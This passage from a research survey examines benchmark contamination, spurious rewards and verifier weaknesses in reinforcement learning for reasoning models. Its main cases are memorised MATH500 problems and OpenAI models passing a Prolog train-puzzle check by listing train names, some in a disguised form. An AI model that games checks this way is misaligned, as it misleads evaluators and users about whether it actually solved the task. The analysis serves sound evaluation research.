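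*VeRA* (2026) provides stronger evidence that changing the numbers reveals models' familiarity with the original problems. It tested 16 models on versions of four benchmarks with new numbers. On AIME 2024, average accuracy fell by 14.2 points and every model did worse, although all the AIME variants had passed an expert audit. Accuracy did not drop on the benchmarks that are easier or less widely circulated.

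Accuracy also fell more on the older contest. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the variants, it fell by 12.8 points on AIME 2024 and 6.9 on AIME 2025. With variants by Claude Opus 4.6, the drops were 15.1 and 6.3. AIME 2024 has had a year longer to spread through training data, so familiarity with its problems is a natural explanation. That familiarity could come from any stage of training, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning in particular is responsible.

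The four large models that Yao and colleagues tested show the opposite order. Their loose scores fell by an average of 4.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.5 on AIME 2025. Some of the disagreement may come from the unchanged problems in the older test, or from which numbers each team chose to change. Each contest has only 30 problems, so a few templates that become harder can outweigh the effect of familiarity. The margin of error in *VeRA* (11.4 to 17.0 points for AIME 2024) covers variation between models but not the choice of problems.

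In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added the control that strict scoring lacks. They wrote three variants of each problem from AMC23, AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 by rearranging the numbers, then sampled 16 answers to each variant. A problem counted as consistent if every variant received at least one correct answer. For the control, they split 48 answers to the unchanged problem into three batches of 16 and applied the same rule. This measures how often a model fails at least one batch when the problem stays the same.

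Their only model trained by GRPO was DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which they compared with an SFT model they had trained from the same base. The GRPO model's consistency was 4 percentage points lower on the unchanged problems and 3 points higher on the renumbered ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if GRPO had made the model rely on familiar numbers, but with 100 problems, both differences are small enough to be chance. DeepSeek had also applied GRPO to its own SFT model, not the one used in this comparison. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL is weak by 2026 standards, with 22.8% accuracy on AMC23 and 1.0% on the AIME problems, so its results can't show how current models respond to new numbers in problems as hard as AIME's.

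## Memorised benchmarks, random rewards and newly generated arithmetic

A drop in accuracy on renumbered problems is indirect evidence that a model was trained on the originals. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this more directly by giving models the beginning of a benchmark problem and checking whether they could write the rest. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning with random or wrong rewards raised the MATH500 scores of Qwen2.5 models but not of Llama models. In their training experiments, they changed the reward instead of the problems, and then replaced the benchmark with newly generated arithmetic. Their evidence is strong that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH500, but weaker that this memorisation is why random rewards raised its scores.

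### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems and varied only what earned the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
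| That most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

When rewards are random, as if decided by a coin toss, GRPO is as likely to reinforce a wrong attempt as a correct one, so on average the rewards do not push the model towards correct answers.

Model families other than Qwen seldom benefit from random rewards. Wu, Wang and colleagues found in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to 57.5% on MATH500 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 32.5% to 26.8%. Correct rewards raised Qwen to 71.0% and Llama to 38.6%.

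### Finishing a problem from its opening words

One MATH500 problem is to find how many integers *n* > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. The answer is 7, because *n* must be a divisor of 24 other than 1. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models only the first 40% of the text, "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Many questions could begin this way, but Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question, about numbers of divisors.

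The researchers repeated this for whole benchmarks and measured how often a model restored the missing text word for word and how often its continuation contained the right answer. The version of LiveMathBench they used appeared in May 2025, after the release of Qwen2.5. The table shows the results in percent when the models saw the first 60% of each problem. The last column gives Qwen's accuracy on the full problems.

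| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B restores the text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B restores the text | Qwen answers correctly | Qwen, full problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 3.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 0.0 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

The paper contrasts Llama's 2.4% accuracy on the shortened MATH500 problems with Qwen's 53.6%, but the comparison means little, because this Llama model answered only 1.6% of the *full* problems correctly. The instruction-tuned Llama answered 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so some answers are easy to guess or recall from part of a problem. Qwen's low accuracy on shortened LiveMathBench problems is also weak evidence, since it solved only 7% of the full versions. How often a model restores the missing text is a better measure,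 because it doesn't depend on whether the model can solve the problem.

The two AIME contests are the fairest comparison because they have the same format and similar difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored six of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. When the researchers showed it 80% of the text, it restored 17 from 2024 and five from 2025. Some of those endings must be guessable, because Llama restored four from 2024 and three from 2025.

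Removing part of the text of the AIME 2024 problems hardly affected Qwen's answers. It got four of the 30 problems right whether it saw 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the text. Averaged over 16 attempts, its accuracy was 18.3% with the full text and 14.2% with 40% of it. On AIME 2025, the same cut reduced its accuracy from 6.9% to zero.

A model that restores a question from memory may still work out the answer. In another published example, Qwen2.5-7B restored a memorised AIME 2024 problem about complex numbers, then appeared to solve it by real working. It correctly reduced the problem to finding the largest value of 324 cos *θ* − 432 sin *θ*, which it calculated as √(324² + 432²) = 540.

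In other cases, the answer itself seems to come from memory. One problem asks for the number of triples of non-negative integers that add up to 300 and satisfy a second equation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored the missing text, wrote a Python program to search for the triples, and gave the correct answer, 601, as the program's output. But the program was never run, and the model could not have checked all 45,451 candidate triples in the text it wrote.

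The newer Qwen3 models show the same pattern. Qwen3-14B-Base restored 43.6% of the MATH500 problems and 10 of the 30 from AIME 2024, but none from AIME 2025. After further training for chat, the model restored only 7.4% of MATH500. That training may have weakened its memory of the problems, or may just have led it to treat a fragment as a request instead of a text to continue. A chat model that fails to complete benchmark problems could therefore still have memorised them.

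### Arithmetic that nobody has published

To find out whether random rewards work without memorised problems, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic. The set, RandomCalculation, starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It joins these at random with the four basic operations, in up to 20 steps. This is one of the five-step problems:

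18² ÷ (34/8) + 89/4 − (49/9) × (56/4) + 62² ≈ 3866.263

Because the answers have long decimals, a model would almost never match one exactly and an all-or-nothing reward would teach it very little. The researchers used a graded reward instead. If the model answers *a* and the correct value is *b*, the reward is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

*r* = 1 − ½ · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − ½ · min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1)

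The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, separately for five-step and ten-step problems. With correct rewards, its score rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced small gains on the five-step problems, which the researchers attributed to learning the answer format. These gains faded on the ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which reinforce wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

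The researchers conclude that strong mathematical ability can't explain the gains on MATH500, because a strong model should then have also gained from random rewards on the newly generated arithmetic. But the two experiments differ in more than contamination. The MATH500 results are accuracies, whereas the arithmetic results are average rewards, and the graded reward gives substantial credit for estimates. An answer that is 10% too high receives 0.45. Another published problem contains a complicated middle term whose value is less than 0.0004, so a model that left it out would receive 0.9998. A rising reward could therefore partly reflect better estimation.

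The inverted rewards add little to the argument. The "wrong answer" reward that worked on MATH500 was given only for one particular plausible answer, so the model still had to follow most of a sensible solution. An inverted reward is given for any wrong answer, however absurd, so it would probably harm a model on memorised problems too.

### What the chat template hides

Much of the gain on MATH500 has a simpler cause, which is that a chat template lowered the model's starting score. A chat template is the fixed text that developers put around a user's message to mark where each speaker's turn begins. Qwen2.5-Math-7B does worse with the template because it is a base model, trained to continue text rather than hold conversations. Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured 50.6% on MATH500 with the template and 72.2% without it.

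Shao and colleagues measured a starting score of 49.4% with Qwen's official system prompt. Random rewards raised it to 70.8%, slightly below the untrained model's score without a template. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5%, 6 points above that no-template score. So most of the apparent gain from RLVR, even with correct rewards, may come from the model adapting to the prompt format. The instruction-tuned version already scores about as well with the template (82.2%) as without it (83.6%), and random rewards hardly improved it.

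Other changes that involve no training have similar effects. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the team behind *Spurious Rewards*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a single worked example in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%. It also found that up to about 20% of the model's MATH500 responses ended in repetition. Repetition can prevent the model from giving a final answer, so any training that stops it will raise the score.

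Wu, Zhang and colleagues take the return to the template-free score as a sign of memory recall, but in their data, recall seems to be only part of the explanation. Removing the template also raised accuracy on LiveMathBench from 5.8% to 9.5%, and on AIME 2025 from 3.5% to 6.9%. When shown 60% of a problem's text, the model could not complete any problem from either benchmark. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain these gains, although both benchmarks are small.

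### Habits from pretraining

Shao and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which training with uninformative rewards brings out useful habits from pretraining, when a model first learns from enormous amounts of text. Their main example is code reasoning, where the model writes Python in its solution although it can't run the code. Before the training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH500 responses. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. The training raised the share with code to 95.6%.

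More frequent code can't account for the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the new mixture would score

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%

That is a gain of 10 points, about half of the 21.4 that random rewards produced.

The researchers also tested the habit directly by making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, so it only helps a model that is good at code reasoning. However, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy even more, so the 15-point gain may not be due to Python. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model gained as much as before on MATH500 but less on the harder contests.

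Qwen2.5-7B, the general model, shows the opposite pattern. It used code in 92.2% of its responses, but was less accurate with code (39.9%) than without it (61.5%). When training improved this model, nearly all of the gain came from problems where it stopped using code.

The two explanations are compatible, since memorised solutions and a habit of writing Python both come from pretraining. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME suggest that memory plays some part. Random rewards raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which is newer than any of the models, all the rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. A general habit should have helped with both contests, but each has only 30 problems, so the comparison is rough.

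### How a coin toss can teach anything

Both teams suspect that clipping, a part of GRPO, helps explain the effect of random rewards. To keep training stable, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set fraction, here 20%, during an update. A token with a probability of 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but a token at 85% can never reach it, because the limit would be 102%. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, so training with random rewards could, on balance, reinforce whatever the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues apply this explanation to habits such as code reasoning, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues apply it to memorised answers.

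When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains, though some runs still improved by chance. In the runs that Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, and clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping, and states that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

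Chen, Li and colleagues also reject contamination as the explanation. A Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 updates with random rewards and no clipping, before its training collapsed. But they note that both the original Llama model and R1 show contamination on MATH500, so this result can't rule out contamination.

They suggest that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If *n* of *G* attempts are correct, random rewards cost the correct attempts an expected advantage of

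*n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*

This is small when nearly all attempts are correct, which may explain why strong models train more smoothly. But it equals the total advantage that correct rewards would have given the correct attempts, so on average those attempts get zero advantage, and the formula doesn't explain why any model improves.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for signs of memorisation. They first measured perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a text is to the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong answers, the MATH500 answers became more predictable to it, but the full texts became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, both became less predictable. This fits the idea that training strengthened Qwen's memory of the answers.

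They also took MATH500 problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treated these as leaked. When they restored part of three middle layers to its state before training, accuracy on these problems fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on the LiveMathBench problems stayed at 70%. These layers evidently matter for the gains on MATH500, but calling the problems leaked assumes the conclusion, since a model could also start solving a problem because it had learned the answer format. In this experiment the model before training solved 78% of the supposedly wrong problems, so many were problems it got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

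In a final test, they weakened 50 neurons in one layer whenever a detector indicated that the model was relying on memory. The detector flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH500 problems, and none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. With the neurons weakened, the model got 19 of the 128 problems wrong. This could mean that most of the new successes didn't depend on recall, if those neurons are central to it, or that the intervention was too weak to block recall.

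More recent work on ordinary RLVR also finds that small changes account for much of the gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the untrained model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. The word could help the model calculate or recall better, since it can't itself contain the answers to 120 problems. Recall is plausible because Qwen3-4B-Base restored five of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in the truncation test.

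### Whether random arithmetic can stand in for contest mathematics

RandomCalculation is a clean test because a program computes every answer and nobody can have published the problems in advance. But each expression specifies the steps, so the difficulty lies in calculating accurately with awkward numbers, whereas contest problems usually have simple numbers and require the solver to find a method. If random rewards work by bringing out a better way of approaching problems, they have little to bring out in arithmetic. We would therefore expect them to fail on RandomCalculation under the habit explanation too.

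Wu, Wang and colleagues tested more suitable clean problems. They used KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. Its Operation questions define new mathematical operators and ask the model to calculate with them. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could restore the end of a single question, even after seeing 80% of it. The researchers trained the models on a separate set of logic puzzles and got these scores, in percent:

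| Model | Before training | Random rewards | Wrong answers rewarded | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 76.0 |

Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on problems it had not memorised, and they helped Llama too. This contradicts Wu, Zhang and colleagues' claim that such gains disappear when the benchmark contains no memorised problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, random rewards lowered Qwen's score from 45.2% to 32.7%. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that random rewards help when the model can already solve many of the problems within several attempts, whether or not it has memorised them.

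Some of the gain on Operation may still come from format. Rewarding format alone raised Qwen to 37.2%, and a base model that starts at 27.2% may be losing marks for how it presents its answers. The result with correct rewards is also interesting because the Operation questions are close to a replaced-rule test, and RLVR on other puzzles made both models better at them.

The best test would give the same model new contest problems, or old ones with new numbers, before training, after training with random rewards and after training with correct rewards. AIME 2025 comes closest so far, but it has too few problems to give a conclusive result. Shao and colleagues mention that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answers correctly when they change the numbers in common benchmark problems, but its accuracy on the renumbered AMC23 problems was more than a third lower than on the originals. They also saw it stop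 writing code when they retold a problem as a different story, which suggests that its use of code depends on familiar wording.

### What contamination does to an edited benchmark

Every test that edits a public benchmark compares a model's score on the variants with its score on the originals, which it may have memorised. Memorisation can widen the gap by raising the score on the originals. It can also lead the model to give the old answer to a variant, and only this second effect is a failure to handle the changed problem.

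A third set of problems, new but as difficult as the originals, would separate the effect of memory from the effect of familiar wording. Suppose a model scores 75% on the originals, 60% on the new problems and 50% on the variants. Memory then adds 15 points on the originals, and the familiar wording lowers the score on the variants by 10 points. Without the new problems, the whole 25-point drop could look like recitation. Equal difficulty is hard to guarantee, but problems from successive years of the same contest are a reasonable start.

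Testers can also sort the original problems by whether the model can complete them from a fragment. If memorisation causes the drop in accuracy on the altered versions, the drop should be larger for the problems the model can complete. This check takes little compute, but it works best on base models, and a model may have seen a problem that it fails to complete.

Contamination also complicates the four-way comparison. Training can make a model better at using what it memorised in pretraining, even if the practice problems don't include the test. The gain on the originals will then exceed the gain on the variants, as happened on AIME 2024 with Oat-Zero-7B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training a second copy of the starting model with random or wrong rewards as a control. If the control gains as much as the properly trained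 copy on both originals and variants, the correct answers contributed nothing to the improvement. Testing the starting model with and without its chat template takes far less compute. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this test would have shown a difference of more than 20 points that could be mistaken for the effect of training.

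## Rule-finding tasks with the objects renamed

Comparing a public problem with an edited copy can't rule out that the model memorised the original or that the copy is harder. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, avoided both problems by keeping the question the same and changing how they checked the answer. They gave models logic puzzles about trains and graded each answer twice. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models often passed the usual check without finding the rule the puzzle asked for. Their training experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour if the verifier rewards it. They also claim that the behaviour is specific to models trained by RLVR, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

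### Which trains go east

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues based on a train puzzle from 1980 (*SLR*, 2025). Each task describes some trains and their cars, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for the shortest rule that separates the two groups. A program picks a hidden rule, then generates trains and labels them by that rule. Over 20 levels, the rules get longer and the trains become more numerous and varied.

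The model answers in Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules. Suppose train0 is eastbound and has a red car, while train1 is westbound and has a blue one. A good answer is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

This means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and the colour of C is red.

The verifier adds the answer to the facts about the trains and runs them in Prolog. It can't just compare the answer with the hidden rule, because the same rule can be written in many ways. The answer passes if Prolog derives "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for no westbound train.

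But the following answer passes too:

`eastbound(train0).`

The list only repeats the label from the question. For ten eastbound trains it has ten lines, and the model can write them without using any information about the cars.

### One answer, two checks

Helff and colleagues call their method isomorphic perturbation testing. After the model has answered, a program gives every train and car a new name but keeps their colours, lengths and other properties the same. In the example, train0 and its car become t1 and c1, and train1 and its car become t2 and c2. The verifier then runs the model's original answer on the renamed trains.

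The rule about red cars still works, because c1 is red and c2 is blue. The list fails, because it labels only train0 as eastbound, and the eastbound train is now called t1. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the old names and fails with the new ones.

The model never sees the new names, so the second check can't be harder for it than the first, and random sampling can't make the two results differ. Renaming the trains in the question and asking again would not have worked, because a model that lists trains would list the new names and pass.

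The check with renamed trains doesn't catch every way of avoiding the rule. A model could describe each eastbound train by its cars instead of its name, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has a long red car, or a short blue car in second place, or a white car with a railing. This list of cases would still pass after renaming, so the published counts cover only lists that depend on names. A stricter test would use the hidden rule to label new trains and test the answer on them.

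### Lists in 1,000 tasks

Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four tiers of difficulty. The second column of the table gives the share of tasks where the answer passed the check with renamed objects, averaged over the tiers. The other columns count shortcuts.

| Model | Passed renamed check (%) | Basic and Easy | Medium | Hard | All shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
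| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 79.5 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 67.8 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 54.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 47.0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 38.5 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 45.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 47.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 41.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

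The two smaller Ministral models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and the chat version of GPT-5 had no shortcuts either.

The choice of check changes the ranking. Under the ordinary check alone, GPT-5 mini at high effort would come first with 88%, and GPT-5 nano would score 84%, ahead of GPT-5 with 82%. With the shortcuts removed, nano drops to 47%. The scores on the *SLR* leaderboard aren't inflated in this way. Nano scores 10% on the Medium tier and 2% on the Hard tier, so the check used there apparently rejected the lists.

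### Harder tasks and longer thinking

Shortcuts are far more common on hard tasks. Of the 500 shortcuts counted in the table, 41 are in the first ten levels and 459 in the last ten. Nearly three quarters of the 500 come from GPT-5 nano, but GPT-5 mini also takes more shortcuts as the tasks get harder.

Most of the rise in shortcuts comes from the models finding fewer real rules on harder tasks. GPT-5 nano failed to find a real rule in about 65 Easy tasks, and in 57% of those it gave a shortcut, listing cases instead. It failed in about 242 Hard tasks and gave a shortcut in 76% of those.

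Difficulty alone can't explain the shortcuts. GPT-4o found almost no rules on the Hard tier, but it gave wrong rules and never a shortcut. GPT-5 gave shortcuts in only 2% of the tasks it couldn't solve.

Helff and colleagues also report that shortcuts increase with reasoning effort, and suggest that the extra computation may go into exploiting the verifier instead of finding general rules. But for GPT-5 mini, going from medium to high effort added about 117 real rules as well as about 51 shortcuts.

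The trend doesn't hold for every model. Helff's laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt has since published shortcut counts for 56 combinations of model and setting, in AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*. GPT-5 nano gave 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave 4, 57 and 11. Its accuracy rose from 55% at medium effort to 67.5% at high, so it had fewer unsolved tasks where it could fall back on a list.

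### Two copies trained with different verifiers

These counts describe finished models, so they can't show where the habit came from. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model before its developers applied RLVR. They trained both on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps with the same settings, but rewarded one using the ordinary check and the other using the renamed check. Throughout training, they scored both copies under both checks, with a maximum reward of 10.

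In the copy trained with the ordinary check, the scores under the ordinary and renamed checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the other copy, the two scores stayed together throughout.

GRPO's scoring method can explain this. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task, and one is a list that earns a reward of 1 while the other seven are wrong rules that earn 0. GRPO gives the list a score of +2.65. On an easy task where six other attempts find a real rule and one fails, the same list would score only +0.38. Lists therefore get their strongest reinforcement on the tasks where the model can't find the rule. The model has to produce a list by chance before lists can be reinforced, which may be why the scores took 250 steps to separate.

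This is one of the best-controlled designs among the counterfactual tests of RLVR. The two copies had the same starting model, practice problems and algorithm, so the verifier is the only planned difference. The paper describes a single run with each verifier, but a gap of 3.5 points that keeps growing is unlikely to be noise. The paper doesn't report how many answers were lists. If a list earned nearly 10 points under one verifier and nearly none under the other, a 3.5-point gap would correspond to lists in roughly a third of the answers.

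The laboratory later used the renamed check in a full training run. AIML-TUDA's *OlmoLogic 7B Think* started from the same checkpoint and added the train tasks to Olmo 3's usual practice problems. It scored 45.1% on SLR-Bench, compared with 15.1% for the standard Olmo 3 7B, and averaged 64.4% on logic benchmarks outside the training data, compared with 59.1%. A control, AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, had the same total number of training steps but no train tasks. It scored 15.7% on SLR-Bench and averaged 59.1% on the other logic benchmarks, so the train tasks account for the gains. It is unknown whether the renamed check was necessary for them, because there was no third model trained on the same tasks with the ordinary check.

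### Whether shortcuts are specific to RLVR

The training experiment is evidence against blaming RLVR in general, because the copy that learned no shortcuts was also trained by RLVR and only the verifier differed.

The finished models Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B were both trained with RLVR, and neither gave any shortcuts. Helff and colleagues point instead to Olmo 3.1 32B, which gave 13 in 1,000 tasks. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers made it by continuing the 32B model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days. The increase from 0 to 13 is larger than chance would explain, and it fits the idea that longer optimization leads to shortcuts. But the model's accuracy on the Basic tier also fell from 99% to 81%, so the extra training changed more than how often it listed trains.

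Helff and colleagues had to presume which OpenAI models were trained with RLVR. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card confirms that the thinking models, including mini and nano, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. That doesn't establish that OpenAI trained them on rule-finding tasks or used a verifier that accepted lists.

The Ministral models are a problem for the comparison whichever version Helff and colleagues tested. The paper presents them as reasoning models without RLVR and gives only their sizes. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an Instruct version of each size, trained without RLVR, and a Reasoning version, trained with GRPO on mathematics and code using the recipe from *Magistral* (2025). If they tested the Reasoning versions, these are three more RLVR models with no shortcuts. If they tested the Instruct versions, the comparison has no model built for long reasoning without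 RLVR, and long reasoning itself could produce the lists. About half of the Ministral answers also weren't valid Prolog, which left fewer chances to pass either check.

On the later leaderboard, the pattern looks more like a trait of certain OpenAI models, which account for 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts, including 140 from o3-mini. Apart from Olmo 3.1 32B, no model from another developer gave more than three. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 80.8% of the tasks, nearly as many as GPT-5, with no shortcuts. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 mini also gave none, so whatever led GPT-5 mini to produce the lists was gone from that successor, at least in the setting tested.

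All of these results come from train puzzles, a limitation that Helff and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark's generator already has a second domain, with houses in place of trains, so extending the tests to it would take little work.

### A failure to reason or a response to the reward

Helff and colleagues argue that the model lists because of reward hacking, meaning that it exploits a weakness in how its answers earn reward, and not because it fails to understand the task. This is a fair description of their training experiment. The copy trained with the ordinary check produced lists, which that check rewarded, while the other copy of the same model didn't start listing when lists earned no reward.

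It's harder to explain why GPT-5 mini and nano list trains. They received no reward during the test, and nothing indicates that they had information about how the verifier worked. Training on other tasks may have taught them to give any answer that meets the conditions they can check, or they may have looked for a rule, failed, and submitted the best answer they had. The reason GPT-4o never lists trains may simply be that it answers quickly and doesn't detect that its rule is wrong, while a model that tests its rules against the examples can detect that none of them work.

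Some of the lists took a less obvious form. In one task, GPT-5 wrote a rule of this kind:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0_1); ... ; has_car(T, car10_1).`

The semicolons mean "or". Each car belongs to one train, so naming the cars also identifies the trains. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that optimization also favours concealing the shortcut. But the benchmark's prompt requires a rule that begins this way and uses only the listed properties, which include "has a car". The answer meets every formal requirement except being as short as possible. A plain list of trains would break the required format, so GPT-5 may only have been following that format.

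Either way, GPT-5 nano did not give the user what the prompt asked for, and it could have written that it had found no rule. Researchers could test which explanation is right by telling the model that the names will change before the check, or by offering it credit for admitting failure. If the model stopped listing trains but gave the same number of real rules, the lists were a fallback. If it gave more real rules, it had been listing trains in tasks it could have solved. The paper reports no such experiment.

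Listing train0 to train9 is also different from reciting a familiar solution, as a model does when it answers 16 to a changed inequality problem. The model that gives the list has copied the labels from its prompt, so tests for old answers would miss this.

### Other verifiers that accept wrong answers

A similar experiment on programming had a different result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 short programming tasks. One copy earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and fixed the main analyses in advance.

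Of 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the small set of tests but failed the larger set, close to half had real bugs. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 steps. At the end, the copy trained on the larger set was only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks. Two other model families gave similar results, and in one of them the share of wrongly rewarded programs fell. Since the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, Zhang concludes that the small set rewarded existing mistakes and did not teach the model to exploit it.

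The two results are compatible. In the train puzzles, a single trick works on every task, so rewarding the model for listing trains in one puzzle makes it more likely to list them in the next. The wrong programs were mostly specific to their tasks. In the largest group Zhang examined, all 55 were different, and learning one would not help with another problem. The programming models were also smaller, so size may have contributed to the difference.

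A reusable trick seems to have appeared in program verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language that can prove a program meets its specification. Some prompts contained a helper function that already gave the required result, and the model learned to return that result and receive the full reward. Its outputs quickly became short and repetitive. The proofs were valid, but the specifications were too weak to require the intended program.

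A developer can look for such weaknesses before training. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated many kinds of wrong answers and checked them with pairs of verifiers, one deliberately buggy and one stricter. The buggy mathematics verifier accepted 83% of the wrong answers. A simple search that kept high-scoring answer templates then reached an average reward of 0.97 with that verifier, although only 15% of its answers were right according to the stricter one. The search used no language model and nothing else that could intend to cheat, so high reward for wrong answers is not in itself evidence of intent.

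For the train puzzles, SLR-Bench now includes both checks, and the one with renamed objects is the standard, according to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)* page. Developers who train on the benchmark will therefore reward real rules by default, and they can still run the old check to count the answers that only list trains.

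## Irrelevant cues added and removed

A model can come to depend on a cue in the prompt that has nothing to do with the task. To test for this, researchers keep the question the same and add or remove such a cue, which should not change the model's behaviour.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant cues to the training problems. Through reinforcement learning, their model learned to search the web when a certain label preceded a problem, even a mathematics problem. Cues associated with programming had no such effect.

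### Searching the web for a mathematics problem

The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search the web or run Python code before answering. Training used 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, where searching helps, and 500 problems from DeepMath, where Python helps. In each training run, one cue appeared on every question from one dataset and on none from the other. Training lasted 30 GRPO updates and rewarded only correct final answers.

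The factual questions came with three cues: a label naming a web index as the source, the tag [REFERENCE], and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The mathematics problems came with three others: the header of a notebook cell, the first line of a Python script, and the tag [CODE].

On factual questions, the model is right more often when it searches the web, so GRPO makes searching more likely after such prompts. But factual questions and the label always occur together during training, so the reward doesn't indicate which of them should lead to a search.

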